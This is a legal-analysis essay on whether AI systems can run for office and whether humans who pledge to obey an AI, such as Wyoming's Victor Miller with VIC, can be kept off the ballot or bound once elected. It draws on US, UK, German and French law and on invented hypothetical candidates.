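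Most of the argument was about whether Miller had to use his surname. He argued that people generally know him as Victor, and that reporters had called him "Victor Miller" only because their style rules require a full name at first mention. He said voters would not confuse him with another candidate because nobody else in the race was called Victor. He also argued that by requiring the surname, Gray was forcing him to express something against his will. He added that, as far as he knew, no other candidate in Wyoming's 2026 primary had been told to confirm in writing that they were a person.

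Miller had a better case for "Victor" than for "VIC" because Victor is his first name, and Gray exaggerated by calling it a "pseudo name". But even if all Miller's friends called him Victor, voters across the state might not know which Victor he was. Lund had raised the same problem with "Buck". The complaint's constitutional claims would have mattered more if Gray had refused Miller because of his promise to VIC. Gray's stated reason was the name, so the court could decide the case without considering whether officials may exclude someone for such a promise.

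Reports differ on when Miller sued. Winger gives May 28, while McFarland, writing on Thursday, June 4, reported that Miller filed his complaint on Monday (June 1). But Judge Johnson denied Miller a temporary restraining order on May 29, so the case must have begun by then. Wyoming Public Media reported that Miller amended his complaint after the denial. He most likely sued on May 28 and filed the amended version on June 1.

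A temporary restraining order is an emergency order that preserves a party's position until the court can hear the case properly. According to the Secretary of State's summary, the court found that Miller was unlikely to succeed on the merits and had not suffered irreparable harm. KOWB's *Artificial Intelligence Run For Wyoming U.S. Senate Seat Rejected* reported that the court had rejected his challenge, and Wyoming Public Media wrote that it had affirmed Gray's decision. Both overstate the ruling, because a judge who denies emergency relief predicts the outcome but does not decide it. Still, Johnson was also assigned to decide the case, so his prediction was a bad sign for Miller.

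No ruling on the amended complaint seems to have been reported since, and the primary went ahead without Miller. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Albany County Official Precinct-by-Precinct Summary* (2026) for August 18 lists five Republicans for the Senate seat: Jill Edwards, Harriet Hageman, John Holtz, Sam Mead and Jimmy Skovgard.

### The nephew who used his full name

Landon Miller had a much easier time. He filed for the Ward 1 council seat under his full name, and KOWB found him among nine candidates on the city clerk's list. If his uncle was right to complain that nobody else had to confirm being human, Landon didn't have to either. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Election Results* (2026) explains that the state leaves local results to the counties, so its results do not include his vote total.

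Of the three candidacies, his is the clearest test of whether someone can run openly as an AI's front. He and his uncle made the same promise to the same chatbot in a joint announcement, while Gray was vowing not to let AI take advantage of the electoral system. He gave officials no reason to dispute his name, and they accepted him. Wolfson had foreseen this in June 2024, writing that there would have been very little legal ground to stop Victor Miller if he had filed under his own name and told the public about VIC.

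Victor Miller overstated the case when he told Wyoming Public Media that the meat avatar system is "bulletproof". A clerk who accepts a nomination form decides that the candidate may run, but not what he may do in office if he wins. Miller has never held office, so no court has had to consider a veto that VIC chose and he signed.

Still, Gray had good reason to look for a rule against the pledge. He called the 2024 candidacy "unprecedented and very disturbing", and in 2026 he had the Attorney General's office to advise him. He relied instead on the ballot name and the requirement that a candidate be human. He may have known of no Wyoming law that forbids a candidate to promise to let an AI make his decisions, or he may have preferred the name because it was easier to defend in court. Either way, Wyoming officials could not use either ground to keep a human front off the ballot if he wrote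 his full name on the form.

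## Can an AI itself be nominated?

No AI system could lawfully sit in the US Congress or the House of Commons, or become president of the United States, because candidates need things that only humans have, such as a nationality and a date of birth. This bar is implied, since the rules for these offices neither mention AI nor expressly restrict the office to humans. It works well enough when officials know that a candidate is not human, but it is less reliable when someone fills in the forms for a non-human without saying so, as the mayor of a small American town did for a mule in 1938.

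### The US Constitution

The House of Representatives' page *Constitutional Qualifications* quotes the clause on House membership, which begins "No Person shall be a Representative" and requires members to be at least 25, to have been citizens for seven years and to live in the state when elected. Senators must be at least 30 and have been citizens for nine years, according to the Maryland State Board of Elections' *Summary Guide Chapter 2*. A president must be a natural born citizen, be at least 35 and have lived in the country for 14 years.

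A lawyer who wanted to keep Aster out of Congress would not want to rely on the word "person" alone. In federal statutes the word normally includes companies, and courts have long given companies some of the constitutional rights of "persons". This doesn't make Aster a person, because an AI system is not a company.

Minimum age requirements are hard to apply to software. A program released in 1990 would be old enough to serve in Congress, but it is unclear whether an AI system's age should be counted from the start of training, its release or its latest update. By any of these measures, today's models are only a few years old and would not meet the requirement for decades.

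Citizenship is the strongest obstacle, because people become US citizens by birth or naturalisation and no procedure exists for naturalising software. Residence would also be hard to establish, since a model may run in data centres in several states at once. The presidency is further out of reach than Congress because the president must be a natural born citizen, and it is hard to see how software, which is not born, could qualify.

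Justia's *Qualifications of Members of Congress* explains that candidates must meet the residence condition at the election, but that in congressional practice the age and citizenship conditions apply only when the winner takes the oath. Each chamber judges the qualifications of its own members, so if an AI won a seat, the House or Senate could still refuse to admit it.

### State rules, and a company that ran for Congress

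Voter registration is the usual obstacle for state and local offices. *Maryland Statutes § 5-202 Residency requirement* allows only registered voters to run for public or party office, and their registered address must meet any residency requirement for the office. Wyoming's requirement that candidates be qualified electors has much the same effect. An AI can't register to vote, so it is ineligible under these rules without anyone having to decide whether it is a person.

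Maryland also uses a narrower word than the Constitution does. *Maryland Statutes § 5-201 In general* begins, "An individual may become a candidate". American lawyers often use "person" for humans and companies together, and "individual" for humans alone. The state's guide follows this usage when it explains that an individual, not a business or organisation, must vouch for the signatures on a candidate's petition. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor on patent applications, and in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that an "individual" in the Patent Act must be a human being. That ruling doesn't bind a judge reading Maryland's election law, but she would probably interpret the word the same way, so the statute comes close to expressly barring AI candidates.

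According to the guide, the registration rule does not apply to candidates for president or vice president, or to those who seek federal office by petition instead of through a party. This is probably because the Supreme Court held in 1995 that states may not add to the Constitution's qualifications for Congress. An AI that ran by petition would avoid the registration rule but still fail the Constitution's citizenship requirement.

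Murray Hill Inc., a public relations firm in Silver Spring, Maryland, tested these rules in 2010 by announcing that it would run for Congress. The announcement followed the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United*, which let companies spend unlimited sums on political advertising if they did so independently of candidates. In its satirical campaign, the firm argued that if companies had the political rights of people, they should be able to hold office too. *Not business as usual* (Okun, 2010) reported that Murray Hill sought the Republican nomination in Democrat Chris Van Hollen's district, with its president, Eric Hensal, serving as its "designated human".

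State officials answered as if the question were serious. Jared DeMarinis, who was in charge of candidacy at the Maryland Board of Elections, asked whether the candidate would be 25 by the election, according to Big Think. He said it would also have to prove it was registered to vote as a Republican. Murray Hill applied to register, and the state refused. Mary Wagner, who ran the state's voter registration division, wrote that "a corporation 'designating' a human does not meet the qualifications to register". Hensal (2010) complained in *Maryland rejects our voter registration* of "a clear bias towards bodied persons". Murray Hill appealed on March 24 and was still waiting for an answer a month later.

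Murray Hill also considered running as an independent, which would have required about 4,000 signatures. In CQ Weekly's *Company Makes a Run for It* (2010), DeMarinis pointed out that a candidate had to be an individual, which "might be a stumbling block for Murray Hill".

Murray Hill had a better claim than any AI system has now, because it was already a legal person with an address in the district and the power to own property and sign contracts. It was still refused voter registration. But the application Wagner refused was in the company's name. If Hensal had been eligible, he could have registered and run as himself while promising to vote in Congress as the company directed, and her reason for refusing would not have applied. Victor Miller used that approach for VIC in Cheyenne 14 years later.

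### Britain, Germany and Japan

Hull City Council's *Standing as a candidate at UK Parliamentary elections* explains that candidates for the House of Commons must be at least 18 and be British, Irish or eligible Commonwealth citizens. The *Electoral Administration Act 2006* voids the election of anyone who was under 18 on the day of nomination. If Aster's developers finished it in 2025, the age rule alone would bar it until 2043. Candidates do not have to be registered electors, so the rule that stopped Murray Hill has no equivalent in these elections.

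Under the election rules in the *Representation of the People Act 1983*, Aster's supporters could do most of the paperwork themselves. Ten local electors sign the nomination paper, and one of them, the proposer, may deliver it. Anyone may pay the £500 deposit on the candidate's behalf. But the candidate must consent in writing, in front of a witness, within the month before nominations close. The consent must give the candidate's date of birth and state that the candidate knows the law on disqualification and believes that it does not apply to him.

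An AI system could produce that text, and a witness could truthfully sign that she had watched it appear. But the text might not count as consent, since the form is meant to get a commitment from someone who can answer for it. The date of birth would also have to be made up. South Tyneside Council's *Standing as a candidate at a local election* warns that a false statement on a nomination paper is a criminal offence, so the person who invented Aster's date of birth could be prosecuted.

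The returning officer has little power to intervene. Under the 1983 Act, he can reject a nomination paper only if the candidate's details or the supporters' signatures are not in the required form, or if the candidate is disqualified as one of certain prisoners or as someone a court has banned from standing. He cannot reject a candidate for being too young or a foreign national. If he received papers in the required form for an "Aster Green", with a plausible date of birth and ten genuine signatures, he would have no obvious ground for refusing them, and nobody could challenge his decision to accept them. Anyone who objected would have to wait until after the election, then argue that the winner was not qualified to sit.

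American officials sometimes have a wider duty. In Maryland, the elections board must determine whether each candidate meets the registration requirement, according to Justia's *Maryland Election Law Section 5-301*. Candidates for a party's nomination must also file in person. The clerk will ask for photo identification, although the state's guide describes this as an administrative practice and "not a legal requirement".

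The British government's policy paper *Nominations* (2026) proposed that candidates should prove their identity and sign a declaration that their forms are true, because some people had stood as sham candidates. A minister told the committee examining the Representation of the People Bill that the identity check would be a safeguard that "does not currently exist" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The bill had reached the House of Lords by September (UK Parliament, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). The identity check would expose Aster Green but would not affect Ruth Keane, who has a passport.

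German and Japanese law also rely on age and nationality. Under Germany's Basic Law, anyone who has reached the age of majority can be elected to the federal parliament, and the Federal Elections Act also requires candidates to be German. Japan's Public Offices Election Act requires Japanese nationality and a minimum age of 25 for the lower house or a mayor's office and 30 for the upper house or a governor's. In Japan these conditions are enough to keep a machine off the ballot, so Michihito Matsuda has to stand in person as AI's representative.

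### Names and descriptions on the ballot

Even if an AI cannot be the candidate, its supporters may want voters to see its name. Steve Endacott did this in Brighton by including "AI" in his commonly used name. Under the 1983 Act, a returning officer may refuse a misleading name but must give the candidate written reasons.

The returning officer's power to reject a misleading nickname does not extend to a candidate's legal name. In England an adult can change their name by deed poll, a signed document that declares the new name. If Keane became "Aster Keane" in this way, the nomination paper would have to show that as her full name, and the returning officer could not reject it as misleading. The change would bring her some publicity, but any seat she won would belong to her, not to the software.

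A party description can tell voters more. A candidate without a party can only call herself "Independent", so Keane's supporters would have to register a party, perhaps with the description "Aster Decides Our Votes". The Electoral Commission can refuse descriptions that are longer than six words or likely to mislead voters about the effect of their vote. It might well accept this one, which would be true, but it would have better reason to refuse "Elect Aster", since voters would be electing Keane.

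Parish councils, the lowest tier of English local government, have looser rules. According to the *Parish election in England Candidate checklist*, candidates may write any description that does not suggest a link with a registered party. A parish candidate could therefore put "Votes as Aster directs" on the ballot paper without founding a party. This means a declared front can be most open with voters in elections to councils that mostly manage local amenities such as allotments and playing fields.

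### Parties and their officers

A British party must register a leader, a nominating officer and a treasurer. One person can hold all three posts if the party names a second officer. The legislation calls each officer "a person" without adding "human", but officers have to sign forms and answer for breaches of the law. Aster cannot do this, so Aldermere Forward would need at least two humans.

The nominating officer matters most here because a candidate can use the party's name only with a certificate issued by that officer or on the officer's behalf. Anyone who fraudulently claims the authority to issue one commits an offence. Suppose Aster's output favours a retired teacher for the Aldermere seat and the officer prefers a shopkeeper. If the officer issues the certificate for the shopkeeper, the shopkeeper is the party's candidate and Aster was only an adviser. If the officer issues it for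 the teacher because she has promised to follow Aster, the officer is a front for Aster, even though she will never sit on the council herself.

This arrangement gives an AI more power than having its name on a ballot would. In a town where one party always wins, controlling the certificates may matter more than the election itself. The arrangement also needs only one compliant officer, whose work attracts far less attention than a candidate's.

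### Write-in votes and minor offices

Some American elections let voters write in a name that is not printed on the ballot, but Maryland largely prevents candidates from using this to avoid the nomination forms. According to the state's guide, a write-in candidate must file a certificate of candidacy a week before early voting starts or within seven days of spending $51 on promotion, whichever comes first. Officials do not recognise votes for anyone who has not filed, so an AI that had not filed could not win, however many people wrote in its name.

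Fortaleza, in Brazil, is said to have had looser rules in about 1922. According to the *List of animals in political office*, its voters elected a goat called Bode Ioiô to the city council by writing in his name, although he had never run. Unlike a goat, an AI could produce a decision on each item before the council. But the council would still have to accept that decision as a member's vote, and someone would then ask whether the AI was eligible to be a member.

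Maryland's general rule that state and local candidates must be registered voters applies even to offices with short lists of qualifications. The state's guide lists only residence in the city for elected members of Baltimore's school board, and only residence in the district for Talbot County's, but candidates for both must also be registered voters. The same rule covers the committees that run the Democratic and Republican parties in each county, and a party can add requirements of its own.

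Other titles have no legal qualifications because they carry no legal power, so an AI could already become a mayor in this honorary sense. A dog called Bosco was mayor of Sunol, California, from 1981 until his death in 1994. Most American animals with such titles hold honorary posts, typically in places with no official local government.

### The mule that won a party post

Boston Curtis, a brown mule, is a harder case because his election was official. On September 13, 1938, 51 voters in Milton, Washington, chose him as a Republican precinct committeeman in the state primary. According to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Milton Mule*, the town's Democratic mayor, Kenneth Simmons, had taken him to the courthouse, pressed his hoof onto the registration documents and signed them as a witness. For the candidate's name, Simmons combined the mule's name, Boston, with the surname of his owner, Mrs Charles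 Curtis.

Simmons wanted to embarrass the Republicans and to show that people vote for candidates they know nothing about. Time's *National Affairs* reported that he thought he had proved that voters "have no idea whom they support".

The mule had no better legal claim than Murray Hill, which as a company could at least sign a contract, but the officials didn't know he was a mule. Murray Hill told Maryland that it was a company and then asked to register as a voter, so an official had to consider what it was. Simmons presented a human-sounding name, a smeared mark that could have come from someone unable to write, and a witness the courthouse had reason to trust. The mule ran unopposed, so no rival had a motive to look into him, and the post was minor enough that few voters would have expected to recognise the name.

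The same trick would be harder now because Washington restricts the post to registered voters in the precinct, and registration involves identity checks. An AI system could pass as a human candidate far better than a mule could, by answering letters, giving telephone interviews and running a convincing campaign website. But the deception would still fail when the winner had to appear in person. Supporters who want an AI to hold power would be much safer electing a real person who follows its instructions than inventing a candidate.

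In Washington today, committeemen help draw up the list of names from which county officials fill a vacant seat in the state legislature. Unlike the mule, a human committeeman who followed an AI's directions could use that power.

### What a "humans only" rule would add

A legislature could remove any doubt by declaring that every candidate must be a human being. For most offices, this would not change who can run. Maryland law, for example, already limits candidacy to humans through the terms "individual" and "registered voter." For Congress, a state could only restate the Constitution's qualifications, because it cannot add to them.

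The declaration would be more useful for party posts and minor offices whose rules nobody has read closely for decades, because it would settle whether an AI is eligible. In Britain it could also give returning officers a ground for rejecting an AI's nomination, but only if Parliament added it to the short list of grounds they can use. Otherwise they would still accept Aster Green's papers, and a court would have to deal with the result after the election.

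An express rule would also keep AI systems out of office if other areas of law changed. Some of the present obstacles would weaken if a government made AI systems legal persons, or even citizens. Bills declaring that AI systems are not persons address the same problem by denying them legal personhood.

None of this would affect a human who runs as a front for an AI. Under a human-only rule, every candidate would have to answer the question Wyoming's Secretary of State asked Victor Miller in 2026, whether they are human, and Keane could truthfully say yes.

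## Can officials refuse a human who promises to obey an AI?

In the United States, officials probably cannot refuse a candidate for Congress who promises to obey an AI. To refuse one for state or local office, they would need a rule that lawmakers had written in advance and that could survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. No court seems to have decided this question. Victor Miller's lawsuit in Wyoming was mostly about his surname, so the answer has to come from older cases about candidates whom officials disliked for other reasons.

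In England, a returning officer cannot reject a nomination because of a candidate's promises. The question is harder in the United States, so suppose that Ruth Keane is American and is running for the House of Representatives. She meets the age, citizenship and residency requirements and gives her full name on the form. Her leaflets say that she will cast every vote as Aster directs.

Keane's lawyer would argue that she herself is the candidate and is eligible, that officials cannot add to the qualifications for the office, that her promise is protected speech, and that officials cannot turn her away because they doubt that she can honestly take the oath. If all four premises are true, officials have to let her run, so an opponent needs to refute at least one.

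### Who is the real candidate?

An opponent could argue that Keane is only lending her name to Aster, which is not eligible. Texas judges heard a similar argument about a married couple in 1924.

The Texas Senate removed Governor James Ferguson in 1917 and barred him from holding state office again. When he tried to run in 1924, the courts kept him off the Democratic primary ballot. According to the Harris County District Clerk (2020), his wife Miriam filed the next day, promising "Two Governors for the Price of One". After she won the nomination, a voter named Charles Dickson sued to keep her off the November ballot, claiming that James would be the real governor and Miriam "merely a figurehead".

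Miriam Ferguson denied this under oath, saying she had no agreement with her husband and would run the office herself. Dickson's evidence was a campaign circular and two articles from a newspaper called the Ferguson Forum. They said she was running on James's platform, that he would have been the candidate if the courts had allowed it, and that the couple would both do their best for Texas. In *Dickson v. Strickland*, the Texas Supreme Court found this evidence "wholly insufficient" to prove a plot to evade the impeachment. The court also decided that Dickson had no right to sue as an ordinary voter, and that only the legislature could settle a dispute over a governor's eligibility.

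The lower court had also asked whether Miriam Ferguson would be ineligible if Dickson's story were true. The judges never had to answer, because he had not proved it. Her denial may therefore have mattered a good deal, but she was less guarded outside court. The Texas State Library writes that she openly acknowledged running as her husband's puppet, while The Fayette County Record reports that she promised to follow his advice. A real governor can follow advice, but Dickson had accused her of being a puppet. Keane could not make the same denial without contradicting her leaflets, and Miller could not have made it after his interviews about VIC.

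In Alabama, a similar couple was open about the arrangement. The state's 1901 constitution prevented governors from serving two terms in a row, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Lurleen B. Wallace (1967-68)*. Governor George Wallace tried and failed to have it amended, then announced in 1966 that his wife Lurleen would run. The National Governors Association records that the couple "admitted frankly" that he would go on making the policies and decisions. She won, and he became her special assistant for a dollar a year and made most of the important executive decisions, according to the association's entry on him.

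Lurleen Wallace openly stood in for a man who could not legally hold the office at the time. No court seems to have stopped her, and she remained governor until she died in 1968. This is weaker evidence than a ruling, since perhaps nobody with the right to sue tried. Still, it suggests that people understood the term limit as limiting who held the office, not who made the decisions.

Keane's opponents could point out that George Wallace, unlike Aster, was a human whom reporters could question and prosecutors could charge. But that difference also makes it harder to call Aster the real candidate. Wallace could have gone back to doing the governor's job himself. Aster cannot take an oath, sign a bill or answer a roll call, so Keane would do everything that the law counts as holding the office. Laramie County's officials likewise concluded that Miller was the true candidate in Cheyenne, despite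 what he said about VIC.

### Can officials add a rule against fronts?

Officials almost certainly cannot refuse such a candidate for Congress. New York voters sent Adam Clayton Powell Jr. back to the House in November 1966. A House committee found that he had diverted public money and made false reports about his spending, but also that he met the Constitution's requirements on age, citizenship and residence. The House voted 307 to 116 to exclude him. In *Powell v. McCormack* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the House had no power to exclude him, because it may consider only the qualifications listed in the Constitution when it judges its members' qualifications.

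The House can also expel a member by a two-thirds vote, and the majority against Powell was large enough. But the justices refused to count that vote as an expulsion, because the Speaker had told members that a simple majority would be enough and nobody could know how they would have voted on expulsion. If Keane won, the House would therefore have to seat her before it could expel her by a two-thirds vote.

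In *U. S. Term Limits, Inc. v. Thornton* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to the states. Arkansas voters had approved an amendment that kept candidates for Congress off the printed ballot once they had served three terms in the House or two in the Senate. Arkansas argued that this was not a new qualification, because such people could still run as write-in candidates and serve if they won. The justices ruled, five to four, that the amendment was an indirect way of adding one. They relied on the principle that "the people should choose whom they please to govern them". A state that kept candidates who promise to obey an AI off the congressional ballot, but let them run as write-ins, would be doing much the same as Arkansas.

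Neither ruling protects candidates for state and local office. The Arkansas amendment also limited the terms of state legislators and executive officers, and the justices left those limits in place. They noted that many early states had set qualifications for their own officers.

However, a state's constitution may prevent its legislature from adding qualifications for an office. In *Dickson*, the Texas Supreme Court struck down a requirement that a candidate for governor have lived in one county for more than six months. The Texas constitution already listed the qualifications for governor, and the legislature could not add to them. Texans would have to amend the constitution to bar candidates who promise to obey an AI from that office. The legislature could change the qualifications itself for offices where it wrote them, as is common for city councils.

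Until it does, a clerk who refuses Keane because she thinks humans should make the decisions is inventing a qualification. A new law would also have to respect the First Amendment, which binds every level of government. A ban on candidates who have promised to follow an AI would punish them for a statement. It would be easier to defend a rule requiring members to decide their own votes, because that concerns what they do in office, but for the same reason it would give a clerk little basis for keeping anyone off the ballot.

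### Does the First Amendment protect the promise?

In August 1979 Carl Brown was running for commissioner in Jefferson County, Kentucky. At a televised press conference, he and a running mate promised to cut their own salaries if they won. Four days later they withdrew the promise after learning that Kentucky courts treated such an offer as an attempt to buy votes. Brown won by 10,151 votes. His opponent sued, and a state appeals court held that there should be a new election.

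The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982). Brown had made his promise in public, where his opponent and the voters could criticise it, and any benefit to taxpayers would have come through the ordinary work of government. Kentucky feared that voters would pass over better candidates for rich ones who could afford to serve for less. The justices said this fear of "an ill-advised choice" did not justify restricting a candidate's speech.

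An official who thinks electing an AI's front is foolish has the same fear, and Keane could give the same reply. The justices also valued campaign promises because such promises help voters predict what their vote will do. Keane's promise is unusual because voters learn exactly how she will decide, but little about the result unless they can guess what Aster will recommend.

Brown's case would also help Keane in another way. The justices protected him even though he could not lawfully have kept his promise, because he had made it in good faith and promptly withdrew it. So even if a state's law forbade legislators to let software decide their votes, an honest mistake about that law probably should not lose a candidate the election. Keane's position would be weaker if officials had explained the law to her and she had kept making the promise.

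The ruling leaves states free to ban corrupt private bargains, even though people make them in words. The Kentucky statute also prohibited candidates from agreeing to support a particular measure in return for someone's vote or financial support. If Aster's developer paid for Keane's campaign in return for a secret promise of obedience, the deal would be much closer to that kind of bargain than to Brown's press conference. A candidate who openly promises to obey an AI therefore has a better claim to constitutional protection than one who hides the arrangement.

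### Can officials warn voters instead?

A state might object that putting Keane on the ballot would confuse voters, because they would see her name but an AI would make her decisions. But she has given her true name and disclosed Aster's role in her leaflets. Any confusion comes from the ballot's lack of room for an explanation, and officials might want to add one themselves.

Missouri tried something like this with a pledge on term limits. In 1996 its voters approved a measure that told the state's members of Congress to support them. The ballot would say beside a sitting member's name if the member had disregarded the voters' instruction, and it would also label new candidates who refused to make the pledge. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the labels down in *Cook v. Gralike* (2001). It held that states' power to regulate the times, places and manner of congressional elections covers procedure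 and does not let them steer the result. The labels, which a lawyer in the office that had to print them had called "the Scarlet Letter", would hurt candidates just as people were about to vote.

A label beside Keane's name saying she has promised to obey an AI would probably fail for the same reason. The label would be accurate, but Missouri's labels were not struck down for inaccuracy. The ruling rests on the Constitution's clause about congressional elections, so it does not settle what a state may print in a race for its own legislature. But the lower courts also found that the labels violated candidates' freedom of speech, and Keane could make that argument in any race.

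Letting all candidates describe themselves would be safer. Washington State let candidates put the party they preferred on the ballot, and in *Washington State Grange v. Washington State Republican Party* (2008) the U.S. Supreme Court refused to strike down the law just because voters might misunderstand it. The state's interest in giving voters relevant information was enough to justify the law. If a state let every candidate write a few words about themselves, Keane could use hers to name Aster, but a candidate who was hiding her promise to obey an AI would write something else.

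### An oath from someone who has given up her judgment

Julian Bond, a civil rights worker, won a seat in the Georgia House of Representatives in 1965. A few days before the House met in January 1966, he endorsed a statement condemning the Vietnam War and expressing sympathy for men unwilling to be drafted. The House voted 184 to 12 not to seat him. Members reasoned that he could not sincerely swear to support the Constitution, although he was willing to take the oath.

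In *Bond v. Floyd* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Georgia had violated Bond's freedom of speech. A state may require legislators to swear an oath, but a majority of them may not test the sincerity of a colleague who is ready to swear it, because they might use doubts about loyalty to get rid of dissenters. A clerk who refuses Keane on the ground that her oath will be insincere is applying the same test, months before she is asked to swear.

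The opinion does not rule out every argument against Keane. In the second part of Georgia's oath, members promised to do what "will, in my judgment, be most conducive to the interests and prosperity" of the state. Georgia told the justices that it had not judged Bond by those words, but they seem hard to reconcile with a promise to always follow someone else's judgment. The justices also distinguished Bond from a legislator who swears "*pro forma*" while declaring that he disagrees with the oath or doesn't care about it. Keane might fit that description if she told voters that the oath was an empty ritual and that Aster would do the judging.

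She could answer that Aster makes better decisions than she does, and that she would only make things worse by choosing when to overrule it. If she believes this, she is using her own judgment when she follows Aster, even on a bill she dislikes. Similarly, a patient who takes a medicine despite her own doubts has still used her judgment in choosing which doctor to trust.

The answer works only as long as Keane keeps checking whether Aster deserves her trust. If an update made Aster's output erratic and she went on following it because she had promised to, she could no longer say that she judged this best for the state. The oath is therefore a stronger objection to an unconditional promise, like the one Miller made for VIC, than to a promise the candidate would drop if the AI went wrong.

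Many oaths do not mention judgment. The federal Constitution requires members of Congress and state legislators to swear to support it, and courts have read such general words generously. When Massachusetts required its employees to swear to "uphold and defend" the Constitution and to "oppose" its violent overthrow, the U.S. Supreme Court declined in *Cole v. Richardson* (1972) to read the words literally as imposing specific duties. A court would probably not read "support" as a ban on obeying software. Winners take the oath after the election, so a defective oath is at most a reason not to seat Keane. The justices in *Thornton* left open whether the oath counts as a qualification for Congress.

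A broader objection, which does not depend on any particular wording, is that voters elect someone to think about public business, listen to other members and perhaps change her mind. Roger Sherman made this point in 1789, when the First Congress debated whether to give the people a right to instruct their representatives. If members followed instructions, he said, "there would be no use in deliberation", and a man might as well lay his instructions on the table and let them speak for him. The House rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 10, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Cook*.

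I think this is the best argument against electing Keane, who would spend debates waiting for the AI's instructions. But if it justified keeping her off the ballot, it would also justify excluding the many members who vote with their party whatever they hear in a debate, and nobody excludes them for that. The First Congress declined to make instructions binding, but it did not forbid members to follow them.

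### Could anyone hold her to the promise?

Suppose that Keane wins, and that Aster's output favours a farm bill she has come to hate. She votes against it.

American law does let states penalize presidential electors, who formally choose the president after the public has voted, for breaking a pledge about how they will vote. In 2016 three Washington State electors who had pledged to support Hillary Clinton voted for Colin Powell, hoping other electors would abandon Donald Trump. The state fined them $1,000 each, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fines in *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020). The Constitution lets each state appoint its electors as its legislature directs, and the justices reasoned that the power to appoint includes the power to set conditions, such as keeping a pledge. They also relied on more than two centuries in which electors had almost always voted as people expected.

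States do not appoint members of Congress, so Washington's power over its electors gives no state a similar power over Keane. But part of the opinion would help her. Justice Elena Kagan rejected the electors' argument that a vote without free choice is not really a vote. She wrote that we would still say a man votes if he always does what his spouse, pastor or union tells him, and that "voting is still voting when discretion departs". That reasoning would make it hard to argue that Keane's votes are not votes because Aster chose them. However, Kagan contrasted the federal rules with the early constitutions of Maryland and Kentucky, which made certain electors swear to use their "judgment and conscience". A human front for an AI would have more difficulty in an office that required such an oath.

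Nobody else could easily enforce Keane's promise either. Aster cannot sue, because it is not a legal person. Its supporters could try to sue for breach of contract, but American courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that bind an official's vote, and supporters who had paid for the promise might be admitting to a crime by suing. Her constituents have no better claim. In *Cook*, Missouri argued that the people had kept a right to give their representatives binding instructions, but the justices found that the historical evidence did not establish one. They noted that instructions in the early republic may have been binding in practice because ignoring them could end a representative's career.

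A Swedish party offers some evidence of how long such a promise can last. Demoex, short for "democracy experiment", began in 2000 with a theme day on IT and democracy at a secondary school in Vallentuna, a suburb of Stockholm, according to Participedia. Two years later it won one of the 41 seats on the local council. Its councillor took each agenda to an online group, which debated it and held a poll that decided the councillor's vote (newDemocracy, *demoex sweden*, 2013). Interactive Democracy (2014) reports that Demoex won three elections and lost its seat in 2014, after joining other supporters of direct democracy in a national party. That party, Direktdemokraterna, makes the same promise in *Our policy*: "we vote as you vote".

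Demoex therefore sat on a council for 12 years on a promise to obey a poll. Denny de la Haye, who founded a British branch, stood in the 2010 general election. According to P2P Foundation's *DemoEx*, party members in Britain cannot dictate how an MP or councillor votes. That rule would have left de la Haye free to ignore the poll if he had won, but it did not stop him from standing. Obeying an AI would be very different, since the people in the Swedish poll were having a say in their own government. That difference is a reason for voters to prefer Demoex to Keane, but a clerk who checks nomination forms has no power to act on it.

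If nobody can enforce the promise, Aster has only as much power as Keane continues to give it. She can take it all back with one vote, so a human front is less dangerous than an AI that held the seat itself, because the human could stop the AI in the middle of a term. Keane obeys because she could otherwise lose her supporters' money, her party's nomination or her reputation. If Aster's output is public, anyone can compare it with her voting record, and she would have strong reasons to comply before an election but few if she did not plan to run again. She could drop Aster on her first day in office, and people who voted for her to get Aster would have no way to make her reinstate it.

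## Once elected, may an officeholder let an AI decide?

Nobody can make Keane keep her promise to obey Aster, but she may want to keep it. Whether the law lets her depends mostly on the office. National legislators can vote on almost any basis, and courts rarely examine their reasons. An English councillor has less freedom, because a court can cancel a council's decision if members treated someone else's view as binding. Mayors run the greatest legal risk, because statutes give them powers they must use themselves. Even then, courts usually cancel the decision and leave the officeholder in place.

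### Advice, review and automatic obedience

Suppose Aldermere's council has to decide whether to allow 40 new houses, and Aster's recommendation is to refuse. Keane could treat this as advice and weigh it against the planning officer's report. She could start from the recommendation and adopt it after checking, for example, that its claim about flooding matches the report. Or she could follow it automatically and vote to refuse without opening the report. If she voted to refuse, the minutes would record the same vote in all three cases.

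Keane might review Aster's recommendations at first, then start following them automatically as they kept proving sound. A court would therefore need to know what she did on the night of the vote, regardless of her usual method.

Two more invented officeholders have made the same promise. Tom Hallam is the MP whose constituency includes Aldermere, and Nadia Rahman is the directly elected mayor of Stanmouth, a nearby city.

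### A member of parliament

Many constitutions give legislators a free mandate, which means nobody can legally bind them with instructions. Article 38 of Germany's Basic Law describes members of the federal parliament, the Bundestag, as "not bound by orders or instructions and responsible only to their conscience". Article 27 of the French constitution makes any binding mandate void. If Hallam sat in either parliament, a signed contract to vote as Aster directs would be unenforceable.

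He could still obey Aster, because a contract being void does not stop anyone from following it. Similarly, in countries where courts won't enforce gambling debts, the loser can still pay. The German Greens who entered the Bundestag in 1983 had promised to hand their seats to successors halfway through the term, so that none of them would become career politicians. Most resigned in 1985 as agreed, but Petra Kelly, the best known of them, refused. Under the free mandate, the party could not force her to give up her seat, but her colleagues were still free to resign as they had promised.

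The Federal Elections Act lists the ways a German member can lose her seat, such as resigning or ceasing to be eligible. Obeying somebody else is not among them, even though a member who answers to her conscience presumably ought to consult it.

Article 27 also makes a French legislator's vote personal. A member may delegate it only in exceptional cases, and only to another member. This would stop Hallam from letting an AI agent press the voting button for him, but he could press it himself as Aster directs. Breaking this rule rarely invalidates a law. French deputies used to vote for absent colleagues by turning the keys at their desks, and in January 1987 the Constitutional Council considered whether this invalidated a bill. The Council said it would strike a bill down only if members had been recorded as voting against their own opinion and the bill would have failed without those votes.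 Someone challenging Hallam's vote would struggle to show that it went against his opinion, because he had told everyone he wanted Aster to decide.

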